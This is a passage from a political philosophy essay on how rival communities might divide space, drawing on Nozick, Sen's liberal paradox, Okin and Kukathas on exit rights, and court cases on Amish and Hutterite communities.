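Nozick had considered a similar problem. He imagined a law that makes every rich person send money each month to one particular poor person. If the law ended, each payment would still do as much good, so he asked why anyone who had supported the law would stop paying. This is a fair question if the good that one payment does is worth what the giver gives up. In the case of the million galaxies, it is worth only a thousandth of that, and people would agree to contribute only because their agreement brought in everyone else. Nozick suggested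 that reformers could arrange for people to start giving at the same time, but the trouble with contracts suggests this would be very hard with a million people.

One proposed solution needs no taxes but relies on a disputed theory of decision-making. Under this theory, a person should treat her own choice as evidence about what others who reason as she does will choose, including beings in parts of the universe she can never reach. If she kept her galaxy for herself, she would have to expect them to keep theirs, so she would gain nothing by leaving the work to others. This argument would persuade only people who accept the theory and think enough such beings exist.

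Taxes bring back a mild form of the oppression problem. Forethought concedes in its note on moral public goods that a minority may have to pay for things it does not care about while nobody funds what it wants. A majority might also spend the money on something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Some people would prefer to cooperate only with their own group. A nationalist who cares 100 times as much about her country's good as about humanity's would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people from all nations.

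The benefits are uncertain too. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. If people in the future do the same, they would not spend more on shared goods just because those goods became cheaper.

### Neighbours who cannot bear each other

Group A gave up its spare galaxies without regret because it did not mind what B did with them. But many people care how strangers live, and the economist Amartya Sen proved that when they do, even a very modest kind of liberty can conflict with what everybody wants.

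*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) considers three conditions on any rule for ranking outcomes for a society. The rule must work whatever people prefer. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher. And at least two people must each have at least one private matter on which their own preference decides. The abstract gives the example of a person who sleeps on her back or her belly as she likes, even if most of her neighbours have a view. Sen showed that no rule can meet all three conditions without sometimes producing a circular ranking, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

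His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two men, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would prefer that nobody read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

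Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's own business, and he would rather nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude". The lewd man has the same say over his own reading, and he would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "the lewd man" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so "the prude" ranks above "the lewd man". As Econlib, an economics website, points out, this ranking is circular, and every outcome is worse than some other.

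If each man decides for himself, the lewd man reads the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. They could fix this with a moral trade, in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd man agrees not to. But each would then be living in a way he dislikes to control the other, and somebody would have to check that they kept their word. Communities could make equally odd bargains. A strict sect might take a pleasure drug it despises if its neighbours agreed to give it up.

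Suppose the 80% cannot bear the thought that anyone, anywhere, lives as the 5% do. Moving the 5% to a more distant galaxy would not help, because the 80% would still know about them. The 80% could offer them a million extra stars to live differently, but if the 5% cared more about their way of life than about stars, they would refuse, and one side would have to be disappointed. Sen's theorem shows that, when people have preferences like these, a society that lets each group decide even one matter for itself must sometimes go against a preference that everyone shares.

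Nozick's framework avoids this problem by ignoring people's wishes about communities they do not belong to. Another solution is to hope that people will not care how others live. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this solution does not easily carry over to Pettit's kind of freedom, which faces a version of the same paradox. A person who is free only because her neighbours happen not to care how she lives could lose that freedom if their preferences changed.

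Ignoring every wish about how others live would go too far. Victoria's concern for farmed animals is such a wish, and so was the abolitionists' concern for enslaved people they had never met. If a group bred slaves in a distant galaxy, a rule against meddling would protect the slaveholders. The abolitionists differ from the prude because the enslaved people themselves had a complaint, whereas the lewd man was happy with his book. So outsiders need a way to know whether the people inside a community have complaints.

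### People who did not choose their community

In the 1980s the French government quietly allowed immigrants to bring more than one wife into the country. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin opened her essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) with this case. When journalists eventually asked the wives, many said polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in a small French flat. The government had respected the husbands' culture without finding out what the women thought of it.

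Okin argued that one aim of most cultures has been men's control of women, and that much of this control happens at home, where outsiders seldom look. A state that gives a group special rights usually negotiates them with the group's older men. She wanted women, especially younger ones, to take part in these negotiations, and thought some women might be better off if the culture they were born into changed or even died out.

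In a later essay, *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), she discussed the right to leave. A girl who leaves school early, marries young and learns that a good woman obeys her husband will find it much harder to leave than her brother would. The people who most need to leave are therefore often the least able to. They also have less influence if they stay, since nobody has to worry about losing them. And a right to leave is not what a woman needs if she loves her religion and her family and wants them to treat her better.

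In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), a reply to Okin, Kukathas objects to giving anyone the power to correct communities that mistreat their members, since a central authority may be just as unjust and its mistakes affect many more people. He does not claim that communities treat their members well, and had accepted in an earlier essay that under his scheme some parents might leave their children unschooled, arrange their marriages or refuse them ordinary medicine.

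History offers some support for his fear. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, often in the name of the children's welfare. An official inquiry in 1997 estimated that governments took between one in ten and one in three Aboriginal children between 1910 and 1970. An archipelago with no central authority could not have carried out such a policy. But children in a cruel sect there would have had nobody to turn to, and under Kukathas's argument they could hope for little except to grow up and leave.

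Leaving can be hard even for adults. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba, whose members owned everything in common, expelled several of them after they joined another church. The former members asked for a share of the property they had worked for, but in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada decided that they were entitled to nothing. Kukathas holds that how much a person would lose by leaving may affect whether she decides to go, but not whether she is free to. That is hard to accept if exit means the real ability to live by another vision, because someone with no money, schooling or friends outside may be free to go only in the sense that nobody will stop her.

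Education affects how easily children can leave the community they were born into. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about 14, because further schooling threatened the community's way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had considered the parents' wishes without asking most of the children, who might want to be pianists or astronauts. Longer schooling would make it easier for Amish children to leave, but so many might eventually do so that no community would remain for those who wanted to stay.

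Designed beings might never want to leave their world. Nozick noticed this problem in his own thought experiment. A person could imagine a world of abject slaves who wanted nothing more than to live there, and no rival world could tempt them away. Nozick therefore added a rule that a person may not imagine inhabitants who, as far as that person knows, are bound to want his world most.

A thought experiment can simply stipulate the rule, but real designers of minds would have every opportunity to break it. The 80% could fill whole galaxies with people designed to be content, without stopping anyone from leaving. The rule would have to forbid only designs that leave people unable to reconsider, so that it doesn't also apply to ordinary parents.

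Distance creates another difficulty. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If each vision had a galaxy to itself, the communities could hardly interfere with one another, but a child who hated the life she was born into could never reach a different one. Nozick's argument for stability depends on people being able to leave, so it works better if different communities live on the same planet or around neighbouring stars, although they would then have more to fight over.

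### Which rules everyone would need

However the groups divided space, they would need some shared rules. No group could attack or threaten another, or claim so much space that others had nowhere to go. Somebody would have to enforce contracts, or nobody could trade safely. Children and created beings would need to know that other ways of life existed, have a way to reach one, and find a community that would take them in. If people wanted shared goods, they would probably have to pay taxes as well.

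Philosophers disagree about how much of this anyone may enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held late in life that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, or rights against interference. That would rule out conquest and slavery but would not require anyone to educate a child, welcome a refugee or pay for a stranger's happiness. Okin would want to require at least the education, while Kukathas would worry about the power this gave to school inspectors.

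The rules also need an enforcer, and a community can't be trusted to police itself. Neighbours might enforce them together, by refusing to trade with any group that broke the rules or, in a serious case, by sending troops. This would avoid putting a single body in charge, but a group as large as the 80% could ignore the others. A common government could enforce the rules against the 80%, but it might become a guardian that nobody could remove.

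Neither kind of enforcement would work between galaxies, because a call for help would take millions of years to arrive. The settlers would have to take the rules with them, perhaps by carrying on every ship AI systems that all the groups had agreed on beforehand. Such systems could protect a child in a galaxy that no outsider would ever visit. But if the people who wrote the rules had been wrong about which minds can suffer, or about the age at which a child should be allowed to leave, any correction would also take millions of years to arrive.
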